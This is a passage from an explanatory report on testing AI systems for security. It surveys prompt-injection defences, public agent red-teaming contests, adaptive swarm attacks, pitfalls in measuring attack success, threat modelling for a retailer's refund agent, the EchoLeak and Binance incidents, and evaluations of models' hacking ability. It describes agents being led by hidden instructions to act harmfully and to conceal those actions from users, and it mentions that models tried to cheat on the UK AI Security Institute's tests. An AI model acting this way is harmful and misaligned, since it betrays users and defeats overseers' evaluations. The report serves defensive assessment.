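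Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, describe manual red teaming as too slow and expensive to repeat often, and favour combining it with automation. For the retailer, that could mean running automated tests after every update and hiring human testers before the launch or a major change.

### Newer defences

Later studies of defences have mostly found the same pattern. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations by having an AI attacker try to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked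 each reply before the user saw it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits a shop that can specify exactly what must never be disclosed, such as a password, but it would not recognise a refund that the shop does not owe.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks against recent defences on a small Qwen model had an average highest success rate of 21.7% when fixed and 41.8% when adaptive. The effect of adapting may be smaller than that gap, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks covered 40 that the study describes as a vulnerable subset.

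### Two public contests on AI agents

Gray Swan, a security company, has organised public contests that test how the leading models compare. These contests are much larger than studies of published defences, which provide little evidence for such comparisons.

The first competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others sponsored it. Contestants attacked 22 anonymized models in 44 simulated jobs. They tried to make an agent leak private data, adopt a forbidden aim, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action. They could write to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. Automated graders judged the results, and human experts heard appeals.

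*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack AI models, more than 62,000 of which succeeded. Contestants repeatedly got every model to produce every behaviour they targeted. Hidden instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. One attack per behaviour made the models fail on 20–60% of behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all behaviours. These attacks were picked from a month of successes, however, so an ordinary fraudster's first ten attempts would probably succeed much less often.

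*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second contest, which concerned only hidden instructions. The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use tools, 15 for coding agents and eight for agents that operate a computer screen. In 32 of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply concealed this. In the other nine, the organisers checked only the action or only the reply. In one scenario, the attack makes an assistant sorting a user's email mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A shop's staff could also miss such an attack, since they would see a normal reply.

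Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main results cover 37 scenarios because the organisers set aside four from a trial round. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13. Overall, attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%).

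More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a test of graduate-level science was weak and could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

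They describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. This is right about access but not skill, since the contest was open to beginners and an expert with the same access could exceed the average. The tests also switched off the extra filters that some companies put around their models, and disabled extended reasoning in most models.

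NIST, whose AI centre contributed to the second contest, considers such events a unique way to test systems under pressure, because contestants compete to develop new attacks.

### Attacks that carry over between models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to see which worked on more than one. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on the related Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who wants one attack to work on many models would therefore do better to develop it on the most resistant model available. Testers can build a hard set of attacks the same way.

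The first contest showed a similar pattern, and it also showed that models from the same developer shared weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on that contest, Zou said that 15–50% of attacks work on other models. The retailer can't assume that changing suppliers would protect it from an attack already in circulation.

Some attacks also work across tasks. In the second contest, one contestant submitted 63 successful attacks, all made from one template with only small changes. They covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

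An attack that succeeded once did not always succeed again, even against the same model. When the organisers repeated attacks that had worked against Claude and GPT models, the success rate against those same models was at least about 50%. The contest had tried each attack only once per model, so its results include some attacks that succeeded by chance and probably some that would have worked on another try.

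### Later models and a stronger attacker

Gray Swan planned to repeat the second contest every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. It also gave developers the attacks that had worked on their models. When the organisers replayed the contest's attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 the rate was below 1% for recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

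Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind take this as a sign that human red teaming in the contest is close to saturation. The evidence is narrower than that, because a replay tests a new model against attacks people wrote for older ones, and developers may have trained against similar attacks since then. Once the organisers stop collecting new attacks, the contest becomes a fixed list of attacks too.

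DeepMind researchers then tested whether a stronger search could still succeed. The attacker is a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each team starts from a stored strategy, and the agents share notes and can look up the best attempts so far. Each agent can test 20 texts, so the swarm has 320 attempts per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the target has just finished a task, such as booking a tutor, and the swarm tries to make it do something unrelated, such as log a set of health readings.

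When Gemini 4 Argon ran the swarm, every model tested failed in some scenarios. Argon itself failed in 13 within the first 150 attempts and in 34 by the end. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 90, and three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each failed in 99. When three weaker Gemini models ran the swarm, none of them broke Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts, so a tester who had only those models would have reported that Argon resisted every attack.

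The actions in this test were harmless, so a model had no reason to refuse them as dangerous. The test shows whether a model obeys the wrong source, but it may overstate how often the same attacker could cause real damage. Google's additional defences were also switched off. In a separate trial with those defences on, a version of the swarm run by GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with only 25 attempts per scenario.

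### What a hundred attempts can do

The 0.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^n. That chance is 39% after 100 attempts, passes 50% at the 139th, and is 99% after 1,000. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, it is 59% after ten attempts.

The contest's results show that real attempts are not independent. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, Opus would have withstood every attempt in about seven of the 37 scenarios, but it did so in 24. The successes must have been concentrated in scenarios where Opus was weak, although contestants may also have put less effort into some of the others.

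Suppose the shop's agent handles ten kinds of task. Attacks on one kind succeed 5% of the time, and attacks on the other nine never do, so the average success rate is 0.5%. If every kind had that rate, 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. A fraudster who makes all 100 attempts on a kind chosen at random has only about a 10% chance, but one who discovers which kind is weak and attacks only that has a 99% chance.

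Attackers also learn from earlier attacks. Kurakin and colleagues measured this by running the Argon swarm against Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the swarm started with no stored strategies, it broke 65 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts each. When it could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, it broke 95.

The swarm also seems to learn within a scenario. It had broken Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 34 after 320, while a steady success rate would have produced about 26. Some of that difference may be luck, since there were only 100 scenarios. The older search program by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 attempts.

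An attacker who has found a text that works can send it again, with a chance of success far above 0.5%. The defender can also change the odds, for example by suspending an account after several suspicious messages. A single success rate per attempt doesn't reflect these changes, so it is more useful to report the share of goals the attacker reached after one attempt, ten, 100 and so on.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

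The two public contests had almost the same success rate, 3.4% of attempts in 2025 and 3.2% in 2026. The second contest used different models and scenarios and required attackers to cover their tracks, so the similar rates don't show whether agents improved. The rate also depends on what the organisers count. In the second contest, people could try an attack several times before submitting it for judgement, and the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

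In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that many published comparisons have faults of this kind. For a comparison to be meaningful, they say, the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each study must measure its quantity accurately. As an analogy, they point out that nobody would judge a new drug by comparing two-year survival among patients who took it with three-year survival among those who did not.

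One of their examples is a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak and 31% for an established one. The researchers generated 392 answers to each harmful request with the new method and picked the most promising, but generated only one answer with the old method. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that at least one of 392 tries works is 98%. The new method might still be better, but we can't tell from these two success rates.

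Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition as an attack. They sent each of 160 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, unchanged, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported success rates of 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that anyone who proposes a sophisticated attack should first show that it works better than repeating the request.

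The requests may also fail to represent the harm being tested. One study reported success rates above 80% for prohibited political uses of two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests behind that figure and found that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

Even with good requests and equal budgets, the grader can create a difference between two systems. If the true success rate is a, the grader recognises a share t of real successes, and it wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes, the measured rate will on average be

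t × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose attacks on two agents each succeed half the time, and the grader classifies 80% of each agent's replies correctly. For the first agent, the grader detects 76% of successful attacks and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second agent, those shares are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second agent looks much less secure only because the grader makes different errors on its replies.

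Grader false positives distort the measured success rate most when attacks rarely succeed. If the true rate is 0.5% and the grader counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is about 1.5%, and two-thirds of the reported successes are actually failures.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, compare only quantities of the same kind, check that the requests really are harmful, and report the grader's errors separately for each system and attack method. A reader needs to know at least the goal, access, budget and grader. The table lists these for three of the tests described above.

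| | AgentDojo search (2025) | Second public contest (2026) | Agent swarm (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The attacker's task in each scenario | A harmful action, usually hidden from the user | A harmless action unrelated to the user's task |
| Access | The system's output and, for filters, their confidence | The conversation so far and the exact target action | The target's reply and a score, but not its reasoning |
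| Budget | Up to 800 attempts per scenario | About 272,000 attempts, spread unevenly | Up to 320 attempts per scenario |
| Grader | Automatic check, with successes verified by hand | Program, language model or both | Program that compares the action with the target |
| What the rate counts | Scenarios broken | Attempts that worked | Scenarios broken |

Opus 4.5's 0.5% comes from the middle column and Argon's 34% from the last, so neither study supports the conclusion that Argon is 68 times easier to attack.

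These objections apply to using red teaming to measure robustness. A red team that finds one working attack on the shop's agent has still found a fault, which the retailer can fix without knowing how often attacks succeed.

### Progress under a constant test

Attack success rates that cannot be compared across studies can still show progress within a single study. If successive models are tested with the same attacker, budget and grader, a falling rate means that the later models are harder to break. Kurakin and colleagues provide such a series. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios each attacker broke within 150 attempts.

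| Target | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Each column shows large gains for the defence between the oldest and newest models, and the rows show that the newest attacker offsets some of those gains. A model's result against itself is a rough measure of how attack and defence have improved relative to each other. It falls from 83 to 18, rises to 27, then falls to 13. Most of that improvement came in one step, from 3.6 to 3.7 Flash. The open-weight models in the study have made no comparable gain, and even the weakest attacker broke each of them in more than 90 scenarios.

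Keeping a test constant is difficult. Researchers rarely release their strongest attack programs, for fear that criminals would use them, so others cannot run the same attacker on next year's models. The only openly available adaptive attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could find succeeded in only two of 80 scenarios. In a public contest, the attackers also change as contestants gain experience and new ones join.

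Organisers could correct for this by keeping one old model in every round. Contestants see only disguised names, so they could not avoid it. A rise in the success rate against the old model between rounds would mean that contestants had become more skilled or the scenarios easier, so a low rate for a new model would be more impressive.

A lower success rate is also useful in practice because attackers need more attempts. At 8.5%, an attacker needs about 12 attempts per success on average, and at 0.5% about 200. That may be enough to stop a dishonest customer who has only an evening to try, but it would not stop a criminal group whose program can make 200 attempts overnight and then reuse whatever worked.

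## Security assessment of the whole application

An attacker who gets text past the model still needs the rest of the application to act on it, so a security assessment covers the whole application. It combines threat modelling, in which assessors work out who could harm the system and how, with penetration testing, in which authorised testers try those attacks on a working copy.

Srivastava and colleagues distinguish a threat, any potential source of harm, from a risk, the likelihood that the threat will exploit a weakness and the severity of the result. An attack success rate measures part of that likelihood but not the severity. The earlier example of the retailer's agent, with invented figures throughout, can illustrate how an assessor estimates the rest.

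### Assets and paths

The assessor begins by listing what the shop could lose. The agent pays about 20,000 refunds a month, averaging $60 each. The order database holds the names, addresses and purchases of 400,000 customers. The list also includes the passwords and access keys the software uses, the written returns policy, and the shop's ability to answer its customers.

Next, the assessor diagrams how data moves through the application. The diagram marks every point where text or code enters from someone the shop does not control, and every point where the agent can pay, send or change something. A path from an entry point to one of these actions is a possible attack. The table lists five such paths, with the weakness the testers later find on each. A connector is the software that links the agent to another system.

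| Path | Who can use it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Email to agent to payment system | Anyone | The payment connector accepts any sum up to $2,000, for any card |
| Email to agent to order database to outgoing email | Anyone | The agent can read all 400,000 records and write to any address |
| Returns policy to agent | 300 employees | Any of them can edit the policy, and nobody reviews the changes |
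| Courier's tracking connector to agent | The courier, or someone who breaks into its systems | The connector installs its own updates |
| Staff laptop to the agent's settings | An employee, or someone with a stolen password | The settings page displays the payment key |

Each path needs its own threat model. The dishonest customer can only write emails, but the criminal group can also send thousands of fake delivery notices, and it might buy an employee's stolen password for less than it would cost to develop a new jailbreak. Tests of the model mostly imitate hostile emails, so they don't cover the policy document, the courier's connector or the laptop.

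### Testing each path

Permissions are the easiest thing to check. The tester logs in with the agent's account, without running the model, and lists everything the account can do. This takes about an hour and requires no sampling, because the account either can read 400,000 records or cannot. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, which makes them valuable targets for an intruder already inside a network.

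Retrieved documents can leak without any attack. Many applications search a company's files and add the relevant passages to the model's input, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. If the shop's search index includes staff notes about suspected fraudsters, the agent may quote a note to the customer it describes. To check for this, the tester plants a harmless marked sentence in a restricted document, asks ordinary questions from a customer's account, and searches the replies for the mark.

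To test how the shop handles poisoned data, the tester can change the return period in a copy of the policy from 30 days to 300 and see how long the staff take to notice. Poisoned components are harder to find, because a tampered connector may behave normally until a certain date. The shop can at least lock the connector to a specific version, check that the file matches the one the supplier published, and test each update before installing it.

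The payment connector needs tests that bypass the agent. The tester sends it a refund larger than the order, the same refund twice, and a refund on another customer's order. If the connector pays any of these, the shop has a fault that improving the model cannot fix. The tester also tries to reach the payment key from an ordinary employee's laptop. Finally, the tester looks for flaws that any web application can have, such as an out-of-date program for opening attachments or a settings page that asks for no password.

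### What a refund limit is worth

In the adversarial test, six of the 200 emails succeeded. Five obtained the price of the order, $80, and one obtained $2,000. The shop's fraud records suggest about 1,000 such attempts a month. At the same rates, 30 would succeed, 25 for $80 and five for $2,000, and the shop would lose $12,000 a month.

The table compares ways to reduce that loss. It assumes that staff catch 80% of the fraudulent refunds they review, and that each review costs $2 in wages. About 6,000 honest refunds a month exceed $50, and 400 exceed $500.

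| Control | Frauds that succeed | Lost to fraud | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | $12,000 | 0 | $12,000 |
| New model with half the attack success rate | 15 | $6,000 | 0 | $6,000 |
| Staff approve refunds above $500 | 26 | $4,000 | $800 | $4,800 |
| Refund limited to the order's price | 30 | $2,400 | 0 | $2,400 |
| Staff approve refunds above $50 | 6 | $2,400 | $12,000 | $14,400 |
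| New model and refund limit | 15 | $1,200 | 0 | $1,200 |

Capping each refund at the order's price cuts the loss by 80%, even if the agent is fooled as often as before. Halving the attack success rate cuts the loss by 50% and might take a developer months. Human approval is worth its cost for the few large refunds. Requiring it for all refunds above $50 stops the most frauds but costs more than doing nothing.

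These totals are rough. Six successes in 200 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 6%, which puts the loss without controls between about $4,000 and $26,000, and the estimated share of large refunds is based on a single email. The number of attempts is the least certain figure, but if there were twice as many, every fraud loss in the table would double and the refund limit would still save more than the new model. The limit would also reduce losses if the estimated success rate were badly wrong. If one working text spread among the fraudsters and all 1,000 attempts succeeded at $2,000 each, the shop would lose $2 million in a month without the limit and $80,000 with it.

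A limit on total daily refunds also helps. Legitimate refunds average $40,000 a day, so the shop could suspend automatic refunds at $60,000 until someone has reviewed them. On an average day, an attack could then add no more than $20,000.

The same reasoning applies to customers' data. Suppose a successful injection exposes 500 records before an alarm stops it, at a cost of $10 a record. If the database shows the agent only the orders of the customer who wrote in, the same injection exposes one customer's records. This restriction would not protect the shopper who forwards a fake delivery notice, because the agent has a legitimate reason to look up her address. A mail system that lets the agent reply only to the customer would help her.

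### Testing again after the fix

Attackers adapt to each control, so the assessor has to revise the estimate as well as check that the fix works. A fraudster who learns of the refund limit can first order something for $450. Thirty successful attempts would then cost the shop $13,500, more than it lost before it set the limit. The shop might then require staff approval for refunds above $200 on new accounts, but it would have to work out how many honest new customers that delays.

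A new tool or connector adds paths to the diagram, so after installing one, the testers should rerun every attack that has ever worked and then test the new paths. They should also use attacks relevant to a shop. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a banking chatbot's attack success rate can mislead if the test prompts have nothing to do with banking.

### Using ATLAS, OWASP and the NIST taxonomy

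Assessors use public catalogues to find attacks they would not have thought of. MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) arranges attacks by tactic (the attacker's immediate goal) and technique (how the attacker pursues it). The July 2026 edition has 16 tactics, which run from gathering information about the target to stealing data and causing damage. One label shows whether a technique applies to predictive, generative or agentic AI. Another, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced, grades the evidence for the technique. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" ones in real attacks.

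The retailer could start with realized techniques for agents and ask, for each path on its diagram, whether an attacker could use them there. ATLAS's description of damage is useful here because it includes business processes that can look fine after an attacker has altered them. A returns policy with one changed number would be an example. For stolen passwords and other conventional intrusions, the assessor uses ATT&CK, MITRE's older and broader catalogue. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record that the October edition added techniques that target or use AI.

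MITRE is also turning ATLAS entries into tests. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes scripts that imitate known attacks, beginning with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. ATLAS can also help analysts find steps that many attacks share. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) covers incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE's analysts afterwards mapped the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS to find "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on. The shop's payment connector is a chokepoint in this sense because every route to the money passes through it, so a limit there works against attacks nobody has listed.

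OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes a shorter list of ten risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August and matched its entries to ATLAS, NIST's frameworks and a standard index of software weaknesses, so a tester can look up a finding from one in the others. The table lists the ten risks in the order that SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports, with a check the retailer could make for each.

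| Risk | A check on the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hide an instruction in a delivery notice |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Ask about another customer's order |
| Excessive agency | List the actions its accounts allow, and remove those it does not need |
| Supply chain | Find out who can change the courier's connector |
| Data and model poisoning | Alter a copy of the returns policy |
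| Unbounded consumption | Send very long emails and watch the bill |
| Misinformation | Ask about a guarantee the shop does not offer |
| Hidden context exposure | Ask for its instructions, and make sure they contain no password |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Check that a search for one customer's file cannot return another's |
| Improper output handling | Check that code in a reply cannot run in a browser |

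Excessive agency means giving a system more power to act than its job requires, and it is the weakness behind the shop's $2,000 refunds. It rose from sixth place to third, according to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026). OWASP has a separate list of ten risks for agents. Its guide for people who build agents, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, covers access controls, the supply chain, protection while the agent runs, and testing.

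NIST's taxonomy of attacks is most useful for writing the threat model. With its categories, "a hacker steals data" becomes "a group that can practise on the same model, but has not seen the shop's instructions, breaches customers' privacy after deployment". Two assessors who use those terms can tell whether they tested the same thing. The taxonomy also includes attacks on a model's training. The shop can't test for these itself, so it has to ask what its supplier did about them.

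### Threats that no catalogue lists

A catalogue lists only attacks that someone has already thought of. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the MITRE project that ended its latest phase in April contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS. An assessor who had completed the earlier list would still have those to check. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, but no edition will contain the flaws specific to one business, such as a returns policy that lets a customer claim for the same parcel under two different rules.

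The maturity labels can also mislead, because they measure the evidence for a technique rather than its difficulty. ATLAS gives only a "feasible" rating to reading a company's technical blog to learn how it uses AI, although anyone can do this. There is little evidence that attackers have done it, probably because the company would never know.

Rankings have a similar problem. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP analysed incidents for the first time for the 2026 list, 7,714 in all. The results disagreed in places with the expert vote, on which the ranking is still mainly based. Prompt injection ranks first, but it would almost have missed the list on incident data alone. Coker (2026) makes the same contrast in the headline *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Experts may overrate an attack that is easy to demonstrate, but incident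 records contain only what victims noticed and reported, and a well-made injection includes an instruction to hide what the agent did. I would not use either ranking to decide what to test first at the shop, because the diagram and the loss estimates are better guides.

Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a short assessment by a software consultancy, recommends ATLAS for threat modelling because teams without a shared vocabulary tend to overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. But teams can also treat ATLAS as a checkbox exercise. In a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, MITRE's researchers found that high coverage of ATT&CK techniques can mask gaps in how well the defences work. Similarly, a team could mark prompt injection as covered after testing one hidden instruction in one email, although that test shows little about how well its defences work.

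### Two flaws in real products

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve that email along with confidential material and place the material in a web address that the employee's software loaded automatically, without a click. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, as critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

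Copilot had a filter for such instructions, and the researchers worded theirs to get past it. The filter might well have earned a good score on a fixed list of known injections. An assessor with a diagram would have seen that a stranger's text, private files and a route to the outside world met in one place, and would have had reason to test that path hard. The assessor might still not have found the route that worked, because Microsoft had blocked most of the obvious ones.

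The other flaw was an ordinary software fault, which Microsoft's red team described in 2025 in its lessons from testing 100 generative AI products. An application that used AI to process videos relied on an out-of-date component to handle the files. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video and used the application's server to reach internal systems. The attack needed no prompt, so a test of the model would have missed the flaw, but a routine scan for old components should catch this kind of flaw before release.

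### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, and that North Korea denied the accusation. The attack took five months and passed through one of Binance's AI tools.

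*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) sets out Binance's account. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September they offered another engineer a fake job and sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, working through that engineer's computer, they used an internal AI tool to compromise two colleagues' machines. One machine held a token for installing software on Binance's servers. Nine days later the attackers used the stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises withdrawals. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the money left in about 20 minutes.

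People disagree about how much AI mattered. Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was that the victim had AI. The poisoned download, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission were all old methods, and "none of it required a model". Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that experts who spoke to Bloomberg suspect the attackers also used AI to research their targets and deceive employees. These experts point to the precision of recent thefts, but nobody has confirmed that AI was used this way. Precision is weak evidence, since a patient group of people could achieve it in five months without AI.

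Segal's claim is better supported, although it leaves open what the AI tool contributed. Neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains whether the attackers tricked a model or used the access that came with the engineer's computer. If they used the access, a model with an attack success rate of zero would have been just as useful to them. In that case, the relevant test was to assume that an attacker controlled an ordinary engineer's computer and check which other machines the AI tool could reach from it. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

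Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key, the secret code that authorises payments, had leaked. The attackers did not need a key because they could submit withdrawals to a service that was authorised to make them. Similarly, hiding the shop's payment key from the settings page would stop a thief from copying it, but someone who controls the agent could still ask the payment connector for refunds. The daily ceiling protects the shop in that case only if it is enforced by a system that neither the agent nor an engineer's laptop can change.

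## Tests of the model's own hacking ability

Nobody has confirmed whether AI helped the Binance thieves, but developers can measure some of the help a model would give such a group. Before release, evaluators have the model attempt an attacker's tasks on systems built for testing. The retailer will never run these tests, but the results matter to it because a criminal could use a capable model against the shop's website. And if the shop's own agent runs on such a model, a successful prompt injection lets an attacker use the model's hacking skill inside the shop's network.

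### From exam questions to whole attacks

Evaluators use four main kinds of test.

| Test | What counts as success | What the model gets | What a defended network would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | A correct answer about computer security | A prompt and time to reason | The need to act at all |
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | Finding a hidden string of characters | Software tools and a limited budget | Systems that may have no flaw to find |
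| Known flaw | An input that triggers the flaw in old software but not in the repaired version | The program, and often a description of the flaw | The search for an unrepaired copy within reach |
| Cyber range | Steps completed, or the final goal | Access to a simulated network | Defenders who notice and respond |

Question sets are quick to run but provide weak evidence of hacking ability, because a model can know what a flaw is called without being able to exploit it. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to act, for example by taking a program apart to find a hidden string called the flag. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* explains that each of these tasks has clear rules and a defined path to the solution. Real attackers have no such rules or path to follow.

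Tests based on known flaws use real software. Contamination can raise the scores, because the fix is usually public and information about it may be in the model's training data. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing flaws made public after the model's training cutoff.

A cyber range is a simulated network that experts build so that each step of an attack makes the next one possible. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) starts the model inside the network, so the model doesn't need the fake job offer or stolen password that a real attacker might need to get in. AISI notes that its ranges also lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. A model can therefore try 50 wrong passwords and lose only time, although doing so on a well-run network might get its access cut off.

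Long attacks magnify small differences in skill. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step break-in at a company. If the steps were independent and the model had one try at each, a model that succeeded at 95% of steps would finish the attack 19% of the time, and one that succeeded at 98% would finish 52% of the time. A modest improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability, so evaluators get earlier warning if they also count the steps completed.

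### How hard the testers try

Evaluators want to know the most a model can do, so they test it with fewer restrictions than the public version has. Developers frequently send models with reduced or removed safeguards to the US government's AI centre, according to NIST. Agreements signed in May 2026 also allow tests in classified settings. AISI has switched off developers' filters against hacking and given models access to the open internet.

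Results depend on details of the set-up that a headline score does not show. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran a joint exercise to find out which variables affect such tests, using two open-source models and two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. AISI says they first ran baseline tests to make sure their set-ups were consistent.

The token budget is one of the most important settings. Testers usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of words, a model can read and write, whereas a criminal group could use as many as it could pay for. AISI uses a cap when it estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model can complete at a stated success rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without the cap, models would succeed too often for AISI to calculate the time horizon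 reliably.

### The UK institute's results

AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes building progressively harder tests to keep pace with the models. AISI's suite of 95 narrow tasks has four levels of difficulty and covers skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is fewer than three tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

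In results from May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, up from two of ten in an earlier round.

Both models can finish "The Last Ones", since each has done so at least once. The results don't prove that Mythos Preview is better at it, because with ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

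The small number of attempts matters more when a model fails. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate as high as 26%, by the formula that gave the retailer its bound of 0.57%. A developer would take a large risk by treating ten failures as proof of safety, especially since an attacker can try more than ten times.

AISI also points out that its estimates can change noticeably with later versions of the same model. A score from an early version tested during training may therefore be too low by the time the model is released.

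### Tests that models have outgrown

In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' hacking ability, measured by time horizon, was doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the new trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and it was unclear whether they had started a faster trend or made a single jump.

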